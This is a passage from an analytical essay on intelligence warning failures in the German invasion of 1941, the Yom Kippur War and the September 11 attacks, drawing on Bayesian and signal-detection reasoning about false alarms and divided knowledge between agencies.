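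Fear also misled commanders who trusted Stalin to be better informed than they were, because the leadership was relying on reports from men who had learned to write what he already thought. Timoshenko and Zhukov could see that the Germans were ready to attack, but when Stalin insisted otherwise, they presumed that he knew something they did not. So did Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the troops in Belarus. On the evening of June 21, someone overheard him say on the telephone, "Those at the top know better than us." Later that night, at an operetta in Minsk, an officer told him that the Germans had removed the barbed wire on their side and that their engines were getting louder, but Pavlov stayed for the show.

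### Whaley's theory of deception

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, attributed the surprise more to German deception. His *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) lists 84 warnings that he believed had reached Soviet intelligence. According to *Book Reviews: Codeword Barbarossa*, he argued that Soviet intelligence collected plenty of evidence, but Hitler achieved surprise through a deliberate campaign that led Stalin to misread it.

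Whaley had already set out the general theory behind this in *Stratagem* (1969), arguing that good deception leaves the victim certain of the wrong answer rather than confused. Wohlstetter had explained Pearl Harbor by signals lost in noise, and Joseph Caddell's 2004 primer, quoted in Psywarrior's *Deception and Disinformation*, uses "ambiguity deception" for creating that kind of confusion on purpose. But confusion can work against an attacker, because a confused leader may look for more information and take precautions against several possibilities, while a leader who is certain has no reason to do either.

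Germany seems to have used both methods. In the Hoover Institution interview, Kotkin describes how Germany mixed falsehoods that Stalin could recognise into Soviet intelligence, so that he distrusted whole reports and could not pick out the true parts, an effect close to noise. The ultimatum story worked as Whaley describes, by giving Stalin a definite answer. His distrust of the reports may even have made that answer more attractive, since accepting it let him stop trying to sort them.

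British assessments offer a rough test of how much the deception contributed. Many British officials also came to believe that Hitler would present an ultimatum, and some went on believing it after Britain had decoded German orders for war. They had no reason to fear Stalin and were not trying to please him, so terror in Moscow cannot explain their belief. BooksDirect's *Codeword Barbarossa*, the publisher's description of Whaley's book, goes further and claims that all the world's intelligence services were deceived, which is too strong, since Churchill expected the invasion. It is also hard to separate the effect of the deception from what Stalin would have believed anyway, because the Germans picked stories that suited him and his argument about two fronts did not depend on them.

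### How reasonable was Stalin?

Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion* (1999) and Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005) rely on Soviet documents that Whaley did not have, but they disagree about how reasonable Stalin was. Murphy argues, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of his book, that Stalin knew virtually everything for many months before the attack. Gorodetsky argues that the intelligence was ambiguous and tended to support sensible assumptions about German aims, and that Stalin's policy "appears to have been rational and level-headed". He blames Stalin for the army's unpreparedness and for frightening his officials into distorting their reports, but thinks it hard, even with hindsight, to find a policy that Stalin could have followed safely.

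Gorodetsky has some support from Murphy's admirers on the quality of the evidence. Steury agrees with Murphy that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring it, but thinks Murphy is too ready to count everything as a warning. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, were not necessarily connected with an invasion. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, also finds that the incoming reports were not all consistent. By June, though, the inconsistencies were mostly about when Hitler would attack and what he wanted, and nobody could seriously doubt that a very large army was on the border.

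In *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, Haslam (2000) rejects the claim that Stalin was rational, pointing out that he had destroyed two-thirds of his officer corps while Hitler was preparing to dominate Europe, and that his purge of foreign intelligence left Moscow out of contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. Haslam also disagrees with Murphy about the intelligence services. He later told the University of Cambridge that repression and backward technology had damaged them badly and left Stalin unprepared.

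Gorodetsky makes a good case for Stalin's belief but a much weaker one for his policy. It was reasonable to expect an ultimatum, and well-informed people in London did too, but Stalin could still have prepared for being wrong. He would have answered that preparing was dangerous because mobilising might provoke an attack. That is a serious argument against general mobilisation but a poor one against hiding aircraft. The Presidential Library dates the government's resolution on camouflage for aircraft and airfields to June 20, two days before the invasion.

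### When more evidence does not help

Bayes' rule, which Blum and Paté-Cornell applied to the missing Japanese carriers, shows how 87 warnings could have so little effect. Suppose a leader thinks a bluff is nine times as likely as an invasion. If he expects troops at the border equally often in either case, 87 reports of them leave those odds unchanged. If he instead thought each report was one and a half times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff, and the reports were independent, six would make invasion the more likely explanation. These odds and ratios are invented, but Stalin's position in June was close to the first case. He had an explanation for the troops, the newspapers, the spies and the deserter, so more reports of the same kinds could not change his mind.

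Stalin needed evidence that would distinguish an attack from a bluff, and there was some. If Germany was trying to blackmail him, it had to state its demands, and it had stated none. Berlin had put off a request from Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, to visit in mid-June. On June 21 the German foreign minister left the capital so that the Soviet ambassador could not find him. Stalin was aware of the silence, and that night Molotov asked the German ambassador what Germany was dissatisfied about. But Stalin seems to have treated the silence as a reason to keep waiting.

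The same arithmetic applies to a warner with something to gain, such as a company warning about the AI it sells. Britain had a motive to warn Stalin whether or not Germany was going to attack, so the warning alone was weak evidence of an attack, and he was right to discount it. His mistake was to treat Britain's motive as evidence that the warning was false. It is sensible to check the parts of an interested party's warning that can be verified without trusting him. Stalin could do that with Churchill's message, because his own officer in Prague was reporting that German troops and equipment were moving to the Soviet border. But the check would have confirmed only that the troops were there, which Stalin could already explain.

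## The Yom Kippur War and the limits of warning, 1973 to 2000

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian tanks advanced on the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel recovered and won after 19 days, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died. Israeli intelligence officers had excellent sources, and unlike Soviet officers in 1941, they could contradict their leaders without risking their lives. Yet on the day before the attack they still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low".

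### The conception and the promise

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that Military Intelligence had clung to a theory known as "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

The theory had some basis. As Copple explains, Egyptian doctrine followed the Soviet model, in which a war opens with bombing the enemy's airfields. Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's air bases, and he thought its air force could not be ready before the winter of 1973. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided on a smaller war. His army would seize a strip of land across the canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, to force negotiations over the rest of Sinai. This plan did not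 require long-range bombers, so Egypt's lack of them was no longer evidence that it would not attack.

Zeira came close to seeing the problem in December 1972. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, he told a meeting that opening fire would be "an illogical act" for Egypt and very improbable, but added that "in our region, logic doesn't always work". American analysts made the same mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* acknowledges that they did not explore whether leaders might seek political gains by starting a war they could lose. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, adds that American intelligence accepted the Israeli assessment and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation, though it was not independent evidence.

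Zeira had also promised the army enough notice of an all-out war to call up its reserves in an orderly way. Israel depended on those reserves, and Copple reports that its planners counted on 48 hours' notice. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for the promise. The army relied on the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

Part of Zeira's confidence came from eavesdropping devices that Israel had planted in Egypt. He later testified that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. But several scholars and former officers say that he refused to switch them on until a few days before the war, and then only for some hours, because he did not expect an attack and did not want to risk losing them. Zeira denied this. If the scholars and officers are right, his belief that Egypt would not attack led him to delay collecting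 evidence that might have shown he was wrong.

### The alert of spring 1973

In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack Israel in mid-May. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, began to ready the army, although Zeira did not think war was likely. No attack came that month. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* states that Egypt and Syria had intended to attack, but that Soviet pressure stopped them and nobody in Israel knew this. Military Intelligence concluded that fear of the Israeli army had prevented an attack, and in September it dismissed new signs of war as false alarms.

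In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts describes what this did to Elazar. Elazar had been wrong in May, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and failed to influence his colleagues in October, when he was right. The story is very plausible, but the evidence is thin, since Betts got it from another scholar, Michael Handel, four years after the war.

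*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, a later study of official records, disputes much of the usual account. It finds that Israel mobilised reservists that spring for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that its war preparations were mostly for the medium and long term. It also finds that the conception collapsed in April, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt and met the condition for an attack. If so, the quiet that followed may have done more harm than the cost of any alert, by helping to restore a theory that officers had good reason to abandon.

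### The last three days

By October 1973, Egypt and Syria had massed forces of unprecedented size along the front lines, but both had supplied innocent explanations. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts were used to a yearly surge of troops. About a week before the war, it announced that it was calling up reservists for the exercise, and on October 4 it said it had released 20,000 of them. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, adds that Syria dug in its tanks as if to resist an attack, and that the Arab side planted stories in a Lebanese newspaper about Soviet equipment decaying near the canal. Like the rumours of an ultimatum in 1941, the exercise explained why the troops were there, so further reports of troops did little to change anyone's mind.

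Some of the warnings were more specific. King Hussein of Jordan met Golda Meir, the prime minister, in the weeks before the war. Historians still dispute what he told her, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. On October 4 Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told his handler that Egypt would soon use the exercise to launch a surprise attack. Alfred Eini, a senior Mossad official, called the agency's director, Zvi Zamir, late that night. Eini later testified that Zamir "was half asleep" and did not take in the report. The Mossad did not pass the warning to the prime minister's office, according to JTA, a news agency.

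On the eve of the war, Military Intelligence circulated a paper that listed many preparations for an attack but concluded that war was improbable because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. Five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought by then that war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who received the paper did not know that.

Elazar put the regular army on high alert on October 5 and reinforced the front lines despite the official estimate. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits him with a clear approach to risk but judges the measures far from sufficient. The Agranat Commission thought he should have recommended an extensive call-up of reserves by that morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

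Zamir, meanwhile, had gone to London to see Marwan in person. Meir's military secretary woke her at 3:50 a.m. on October 6 to tell her the result of the meeting. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Zamir's message, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, gave the time as "towards evening". The army prepared for 6 p.m., but the attack began at 2 p.m., so it lost another four hours. Meir ordered a full mobilisation that morning, and the commission praised her for it.

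A summary of research by the Israeli institute INSS (2025) groups the 1973 war with the German invasion of the Soviet Union as cases in which reliable warnings were available but misinterpreted. In 1973, warnings also failed to reach ministers who might have believed them, because Zamir was sleepy during his telephone call and analysts did not report their doubts.

### A situational or a fundamental surprise

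Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise gives two readings of 1973. Bar counts a surprise as fundamental only if the victim had never considered such an event possible. By that test, the war was a situational surprise, because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were the main subject of Israeli intelligence. Israel also recovered quickly, as Bar's account predicts, because it already had the sources, linguists and specialists it needed. Bar contrasts this with the Iranian revolution of 1979. Western and Israeli services had relied on the Shah's own security agencies to judge the public mood, knew little about the clergy, and struggled for years to understand the new government.

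Shlaim's account makes the surprise of 1973 look more fundamental than Chaim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, had suggested. Bar-Lev said that only the timing surprised Israel, but Shlaim points out that the army was also unready for so many anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and for a large crossing of the canal. Israel's official theory of "secure borders" held that the enemy would not attack the 1967 lines because any attack was bound to fail. This was a mistake about Israel's own strength, and Lanir's idea of fundamental surprise includes such mistakes. Lanir also argued that Israeli analysts had tried to understand Egypt's strategy by accumulating reports, a method suited to tactical intelligence.

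Shlaim's reading seems to better explain why the warnings failed, and Bar's to better explain the recovery. Israel knew the enemy armies well enough to fight them once the war began, but more photographs of Egyptian troops could not have corrected the belief that Egypt would be foolish to attack.

### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation could prevent every failure like this one, because the evidence before an attack is ambiguous, leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and reforms weaken as the shock that prompted them fades. He thought the usual remedies either took more time than leaders have or created new problems while solving old ones.

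Centralisation is the clearest example. Before Pearl Harbor, American intelligence was scattered, and nobody at the centre had put it together. Israel had the opposite arrangement, in which only Military Intelligence produced national estimates, so when it was wrong, ministers had no other estimate to compare. The Agranat Commission recommended that several bodies assess intelligence independently. Israel largely took this advice, and Hamas's attack in 2023 tested it. Betts compared the commission's proposals with their American equivalents. The United States already had nearly all of these in 1973, and the war surprised it too.

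Having several agencies also creates gaps between them. In September 1973 an intern at the US National Security Agency concluded that war was imminent and gradually won over some colleagues, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. But the rules barred the agency from producing finished assessments, and the CIA was sceptical when she briefed it on October 4. Betts returned to the problem in a 2007 book. *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of the book, summarises his view that policymakers cannot insist on both many opinions and a single agreed line.

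More dissent would probably have helped Israel in 1973, when most of the responsible analysts disagreed with the estimate and the people relying on it did not know this. But Betts warns that giving every view equal support strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones, and leaves leaders who are not experts to choose between experts. A permanent devil's advocate who objects to every estimate is as likely to object to a correct one as to a mistaken one, so by Bayes' rule a leader learns nothing from the objection alone and has to study the argument. Betts notes that even he, as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

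A rule about which evidence to trust can correct one failure but cause another. Before the 1973 war, officials disregarded raw signs of an attack because finished estimates contradicted them. A US Senate committee found that decision-makers in the 1974 Cyprus crisis had concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected the analysis.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Another obvious remedy is to raise the alarm more readily. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, shows when this helps, using two rates. The hit rate is the share of real attacks preceded by an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which an alarm sounds.

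Suppose that an attack is coming in 1% of weeks, and that an intelligence service has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 weeks there will be 10 attacks, and the service will warn of 9. There will also be 990 quiet weeks, and it will raise the alarm in 99 of them. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

chance of attack after an alarm = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 8.3%

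Eleven of every twelve alarms are therefore false, even though the service is good at its job, because quiet weeks are far more common than attacks. A leader who responded to eight alarms in a row would have about an even chance of seeing no attack after any of them.

It may still be right to respond to every alarm. If responding costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 when an attack is coming, it is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The 8.3% chance after an alarm is above that threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the chance falls to 4.3%, and responding is no longer worthwhile. The false-alarm rate at which responding breaks even is about 17%.

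An intelligence service can catch more attacks by requiring less evidence before it warns, but it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in quiet weeks, and a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average before attacks. If the service starts out catching 90% of attacks and raising false alarms in 10% of quiet weeks, then lowers its standard until it catches 97% of attacks, its false-alarm rate rises to about 25%. The table compares the results over 1,000 weeks if leaders act on every alarm.

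| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance an alarm is real | Loss averted | Cost of acting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 180 | 108 | +72 |
| 90% and 20% | 9 | 198 | 4.3% | 180 | 207 | −27 |
| 97% and 25% | 9.7 | 247.5 | 3.8% | 194 | 257 | −63 |

The service misses the fewest attacks in the bottom row, but the country would still do better to ignore it, which illustrates Betts's dilemma. After a disaster, the service faces strong pressure to warn more readily, and leaders may then have good reason to stop listening. To catch more attacks without raising more false alarms, the service needs evidence that better distinguishes attacks from quiet weeks.

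Counting correct forecasts is a bad way to judge a forecaster. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year colleagues brought him predictions of war, and he denied them. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

Real intelligence services do not know these rates, because surprise attacks are too rare to measure them well. But the example shows why Military Intelligence's report of a "low" probability of war was not enough for Israeli leaders to decide whether to act. An 8% chance and a 1% chance are both "low", but with the losses assumed here, only the first justifies mobilising.

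### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Shlaim observed that an intelligence service may be discredited if its warning leads the enemy to cancel an attack. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that Zamir, in his message from London, suggested Israel might avert the war by making the plan public. If Israel had done so and peace had followed, Marwan's 99% forecast would have looked like a serious mistake.

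This distorts the record from which leaders learn. If the enemy cancels half of the attacks it sees Israel preparing for, only 4.5 of the 108 alarms from the good service in the top row of the table, or 4.2%, will precede an attack. An official reviewing the files would see that this is below the 5% threshold and recommend ignoring the alarms, although half of their benefit had come from the cancelled attacks.

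The spring of 1973 could have left such a record. If The Algemeiner is right, Soviet pressure prevented a war in May, not Israel's preparations, but Israeli officers could not have known that in September. They had seen an alert followed by peace, as they would have if Egypt had never meant to attack or if the alert had deterred it.

### Acting before the warning is clear

Copple argues that Israel's mistake was to build its plans around receiving a warning that left no doubt. She recalls a recent planning session at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" and, after more than 90 minutes, disagreed more strongly than when they began. Such a standard also helps the attacker. Copple notes that Egypt only had to produce enough contrary evidence to keep Israel from calling up its reserves two days early, and did not have to hide its army. Wirtz similarly argues in *The Key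 to Intelligence Success* that officials who prefer to wait for clear evidence generally get it too late to act effectively.

Copple would have planners act on ambiguous warning instead, judging by an opponent's posture and readiness to start a war. Weaker evidence usually brings more false alarms, and above a certain rate a full response does more harm than good, but a government can choose a smaller response. Suppose that putting the regular army on alert costs 0.1 and averts a loss of 5. The alert is then justified when the chance of attack is above 2%, so an alarm that means a 4.3% chance justifies the alert but not a full mobilisation.

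Elazar's alert on October 5 was a measure of this kind. The Agranat Commission thought he should have gone further, with a partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the armies facing them. Copple's advice is strongest for measures that a country can easily repeat. How well it applies to a full call-up, which takes reservists across the country away from their jobs, depends on how often the alarms are false.

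### Inevitable in general, avoidable in particular

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz 2024) finds a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that accurate signals will always be in the system before a major failure and yet that failures are inevitable. Reform can still do a great deal of good even if failures are inevitable. If a country has a 5% chance of a disastrous surprise each year, it has a 92% chance of at least one in 50 years. Halving the yearly risk lowers this only to 72%, but it cuts the expected number of disasters from 2.5 to 1.25.

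Betts wrote in his 2007 book that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", but he did not draw the fatalist conclusion either. According to FAS's *In Print Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), he recommended incremental changes over radical ones.

Other scholars put more weight on individuals. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott compared failures and successes within the same wars, and stressed leaders' narcissism and their need for "cognitive closure", a desire to settle a question and stop considering it. Their comparison suggests that different people can do better with similar evidence, which is a reason not to treat warning failure as inevitable. ISSF, a forum for security studies, published a roundtable on their book in which the reviewers agreed with them that Americans expect too much from reorganisation. One reviewer, Dahl, thought it plausible that leaders learn from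 an initial surprise but had reservations about how well the cases showed it. INSS's *Sudden Attack*, a review of another book by Bar-Joseph, reports his view that warning often fails because of deliberate actions by intelligence chiefs. Zeira's alleged refusal to use the listening devices would be an example.

Israeli officials could have made several decisions differently in 1973 without foreseeing the date of the attack. Zeira could have declined to promise a warning, and he could have told ministers that his analysts disagreed. The army could have planned to hold the fronts without its reserves. Zamir could have asked Eini the next morning what the call had been about. Shlaim cautions that the Agranat Commission, knowing the outcome, paid too little attention to the evidence against an attack. This is a fair defence of the officers who mistook the build-up for an exercise, but a much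 weaker one of Zeira's promise, which was unsound when he made it, regardless of what Egypt did next.

Like Wohlstetter, Shlaim wanted analysts to state their assumptions, and he also recommended testing the evidence against several theories. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) devotes a chapter to one way of doing this, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and asks which of them each piece of evidence counts against. In 1973 an analyst could have compared "Egypt is waiting for long-range bombers" with "Egypt will fight a limited war without them". Quiet airfields would have fitted both, so the analyst would have had to look for evidence that fitted only one, such as a change in how Egypt was using its anti-aircraft missiles.

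## September 11, 2001: knowledge divided between agencies

In 2001 the United States had several intelligence agencies, as the Agranat Commission had wanted for Israel. The CIA worked abroad, the FBI investigated crime and terrorism at home, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications. On September 11, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. American leaders had received strategic warning about al-Qaeda. Lower-level officials also had specific evidence about some of the plotters, but most of it never reached anyone who could have used it.

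Two examples show how knowledge was divided between agencies before the attacks. Two known al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, entered the United States, and an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memo about flight schools. The main accounts are *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which oversees the FBI, and *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report.

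### Two men with visas

In late 1999 the NSA intercepted messages about an "operational cadre" that planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in January. The messages gave only first names, including Khalid and Nawaf. CIA officers identified Khalid as Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a US visa.

| When | Who had the knowledge | Who lacked it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
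| January 2000 | The NSA could have found Nawaf's full name in its files, and the State Department had a record of his visa | The CIA | Staff at the NSA waited for requests, and the CIA made none |
| January 2000 | CIA officers knew about Mihdhar's visa | The FBI and the State Department's watch-list staff | A supervisor's hold on a message, and no habit of listing suspects |
| March 2000 | The CIA had a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | The FBI | Nobody at CIA headquarters took charge of the case |
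| January 2001 | The CIA learned that a planner of the bombing of the USS *Cole* had been at the Malaysia meeting | FBI agents investigating the bombing | The CIA still had no routine for alerting the FBI |
| June 2001 | A CIA analyst knew why the agency had photographed Mihdhar | New York FBI agents who saw the photograph and asked | The analyst told them the information was not yet for release |
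| August 2001 | FBI headquarters knew both men were probably in the country | Most FBI field offices and the aviation authorities | Low priority for intelligence cases, and a misunderstood legal rule |

The hold in January 2000 is the strangest of these steps. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, whom the OIG calls Dwight, read about the visa within hours and began drafting a message to the FBI at about 9:30 a.m. At about 4 p.m. a CIA desk officer, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, added a note telling him to hold off for now. About three hours later the desk officer cabled CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had already gone to the FBI. The OIG found nothing to confirm this. Only supervisors could release such messages, and Dwight had no authority to tell the FBI informally, even by telephone. About a week later he e-mailed the deputy chief to ask whether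 the message was "a no go", and the CIA could not find a reply. Everyone involved said they remembered none of this, so the reason for the hold is still unknown.

The CIA often shared information with the FBI. The bin Laden unit sent out more than 1,000 such messages between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, most of them to the FBI. A CIA officer working at the FBI's operations centre briefed two FBI supervisors on Mihdhar's trip to Malaysia. He then e-mailed colleagues a detailed record of what he had said, in case the FBI later complained that he had left something out. The e-mail does not mention Mihdhar's visa, which the officer had read about.

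Habit explains some of this. According to *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), the CIA had never routinely put al-Qaeda suspects on the State Department's watch list, and one employee told Congress that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to do so. Mihdhar and Hazmi lived under their real names in San Diego, where they rented rooms from an FBI informant and Hazmi was listed in the telephone book.

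The FBI finally learned in late August 2001 that the men were probably in the country. The analyst handling the case was worried enough to telephone New York before finishing the paperwork, but she marked the search "routine" and opened it as an intelligence investigation rather than a criminal one. She, her supervisor and an FBI legal expert all believed that "the wall", a set of rules on sharing information between the two kinds of investigation, left them no choice. Zegart says they were wrong. Convictions advanced careers at the FBI, so few agents wanted intelligence work, and the case went to an agent just out of his first year. On August 29 another New York agent e-mailed headquarters that "someday someone will die". On the night of the attacks, an agent in New York requested a search of public records and within hours had a San Diego address for Mihdhar.

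It is hard to know what an earlier search would have achieved. Zegart thinks surveillance could have led the FBI to all but one of the four hijacking teams, since Hazmi met members of at least three that summer. The 9/11 Commission was more cautious. It doubted that a watch list alone would have prevented the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to enter the country. Patient surveillance might have done more, but it could also have failed. The CIA had already lost both men in January 2000, when they took a two-hour flight to Bangkok and arrived before its request for help did.

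### The Phoenix memo

Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, noticed that several people under investigation for links to Islamist extremism were studying aviation in Arizona. In a memo dated July 10, 2001, he suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation colleges. He asked headquarters to consider contacting the colleges through field offices, consulting other intelligence agencies, and seeking authority to check students' visas.

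He addressed the memo to six people at headquarters and two agents in New York. His office did not enter it in the FBI's computer system until July 27. The system notified only the employee assigned to deal with a document, not the people it was addressed to. An assistant used the memo's case number to assign it, and it went to an analyst in the wrong unit. She took it to a colleague in the bin Laden unit, who agreed to handle it, and then marked the task closed because her chief wanted tasks closed promptly. The colleague wrote a to-do list on a sticky note and sent the memo to an analyst in another field office, who did not reply. The colleague was also dealing with reports of imminent attacks and did not get back to the memo before September 11.

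No supervisor at headquarters read the memo. The FBI had a separate division for broad analysis, but its last specialist on bin Laden had transferred in July and nobody had replaced her. In New York the memo arrived marked "read and clear", meaning no action was necessary. One of the two agents it was sent to there read it and thought the theory was faulty. The other didn't see it until after the attacks.

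Zegart calls the memo an outstanding piece of strategic analysis, but readers who doubted it had some good arguments. Many men from the Middle East trained at American flight schools because the schools were cheap and good, so finding some there was weak evidence of a plot. The bin Laden analyst also thought that the main suspect's links were to a Chechen rebel leader who did not take orders from bin Laden. Williams marked the memo "routine" because he knew of no specific threat. He was thinking of graduates who might get jobs in aviation and plant explosives or tamper with aircraft, rather than pilots on suicide missions. But the FBI had no procedure that would have led any of the memo's readers to test his theory.

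### Moussaoui and the president's briefing

On August 15, a flight school employee in Minnesota called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a student with no pilot's licence who had paid more than $6,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Local agents soon concluded that he and others were probably planning to seize an aircraft. They arrested him and spent the next four weeks trying to get a warrant to search his belongings. Nobody on the case had seen the Phoenix memo, which might have helped them get one. The FBI also had a terrorist in custody who could have identified Moussaoui as an al-Qaeda member, but nobody asked him.

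George Tenet, who headed the CIA and nominally the whole intelligence community, learned of the arrest in late August from a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He took no action because he considered it an FBI case. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until September 11.

President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of that summer's threats pointed to the United States. On August 6, between these two episodes, the CIA responded with the most famous document of the affair, an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, it was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the president's daily briefings that year, and the first about an attack in the United States. Two of the analysts involved wanted to convey that the danger was current and serious. Bush told the commission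 that he read the article as history, and that he was heartened to see that the FBI was running about 70 investigations.

Both accounts are believable. By Zegart's word count, 82% of the article covered 1993 to 1999. The figure of 70 investigations was inflated, partly because the FBI had counted individual suspects separately, and the CIA had repeated it without checking. The people reported to be watching federal buildings in New York turned out to be Yemeni tourists taking photographs. The article did not mention the Phoenix memo, or Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's arrival, which the CIA had known about for more than a year. Bush said that if his advisers had told him of a cell in the country, they would have acted. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the warning he received was strategic and lacked the details that might have made it tactical.

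### Nobody in charge of the whole

The 9/11 Commission divided the government's failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. On management, it compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs while no attending physician oversees the patient. When it asked who had been responsible for following Mihdhar and Hazmi, the CIA's head of operations said everyone involved was responsible. The head of the al-Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to direct the work.

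The same thing happened among senior officials. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior CIA officials that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and he wanted no resources spared. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that it was meant for other agencies.

Divided responsibility can make a large group less reliable than one person. MideastWeb, a website on the Middle East, quotes a New York Times report that 50 to 60 CIA officers knew of intelligence reports about the two men in 2000. If each of 55 officers independently had a 5% chance of making sure the FBI knew, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94% (1 − 0.95^55). If each officer assumed that a colleague had done it, and the individual chance fell to 0.1%, the group's chance would fall to about 5%. A single officer with sole responsibility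 who remembered nine times in ten would be far more reliable than that group.

Dividing knowledge between agencies can also make a serious threat look unlikely to each of them. Suppose the odds that al-Qaeda is preparing a hijacking with its own pilots in America start at 1 to 1,000, and that the two men's arrival, the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest each independently multiply those odds by eight. An office with one of these clues would put the chance at less than 1%, while an official with all three would put it at about 34%. These figures are invented, and an official who saw everything would also have seen much more noise. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, estimated that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands.

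### Making imagination a routine

The commission wrote of a failure of imagination, but it recognized that some people had thought of crashing an airliner into a building before the attacks. In 1995 a captured terrorist told police in the Philippines that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists flew a stolen jet full of explosives towards Washington. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered a "suicide hijacking operation" in 1999, but judged it unlikely because hijackers who died could not negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic.

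Officials also misjudged the scale of the danger. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. A week before the attacks, Clarke urged Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds".

The commission wanted to make imagination "routine", even bureaucratic, so that it would not depend on one gifted person. It took four steps from methods that American analysts had developed after Pearl Harbor, mainly for use against the Soviet Union, and described what each could have contributed before September 11:

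1. Work out how an enemy might carry out a surprise attack. Analysts taking al-Qaeda's side would soon have seen that it needed suicide attackers who could fly large jets.
2. List the signs that would give such an attack away, such as suspects taking flight lessons or trying to buy advanced simulators.
3. Tell collectors to look for those signs. The Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would then have matched a list that somebody was already keeping.
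4. Strengthen defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange earlier warning. Airlines could have hardened cockpit doors and trained crews for a different kind of hijacking.

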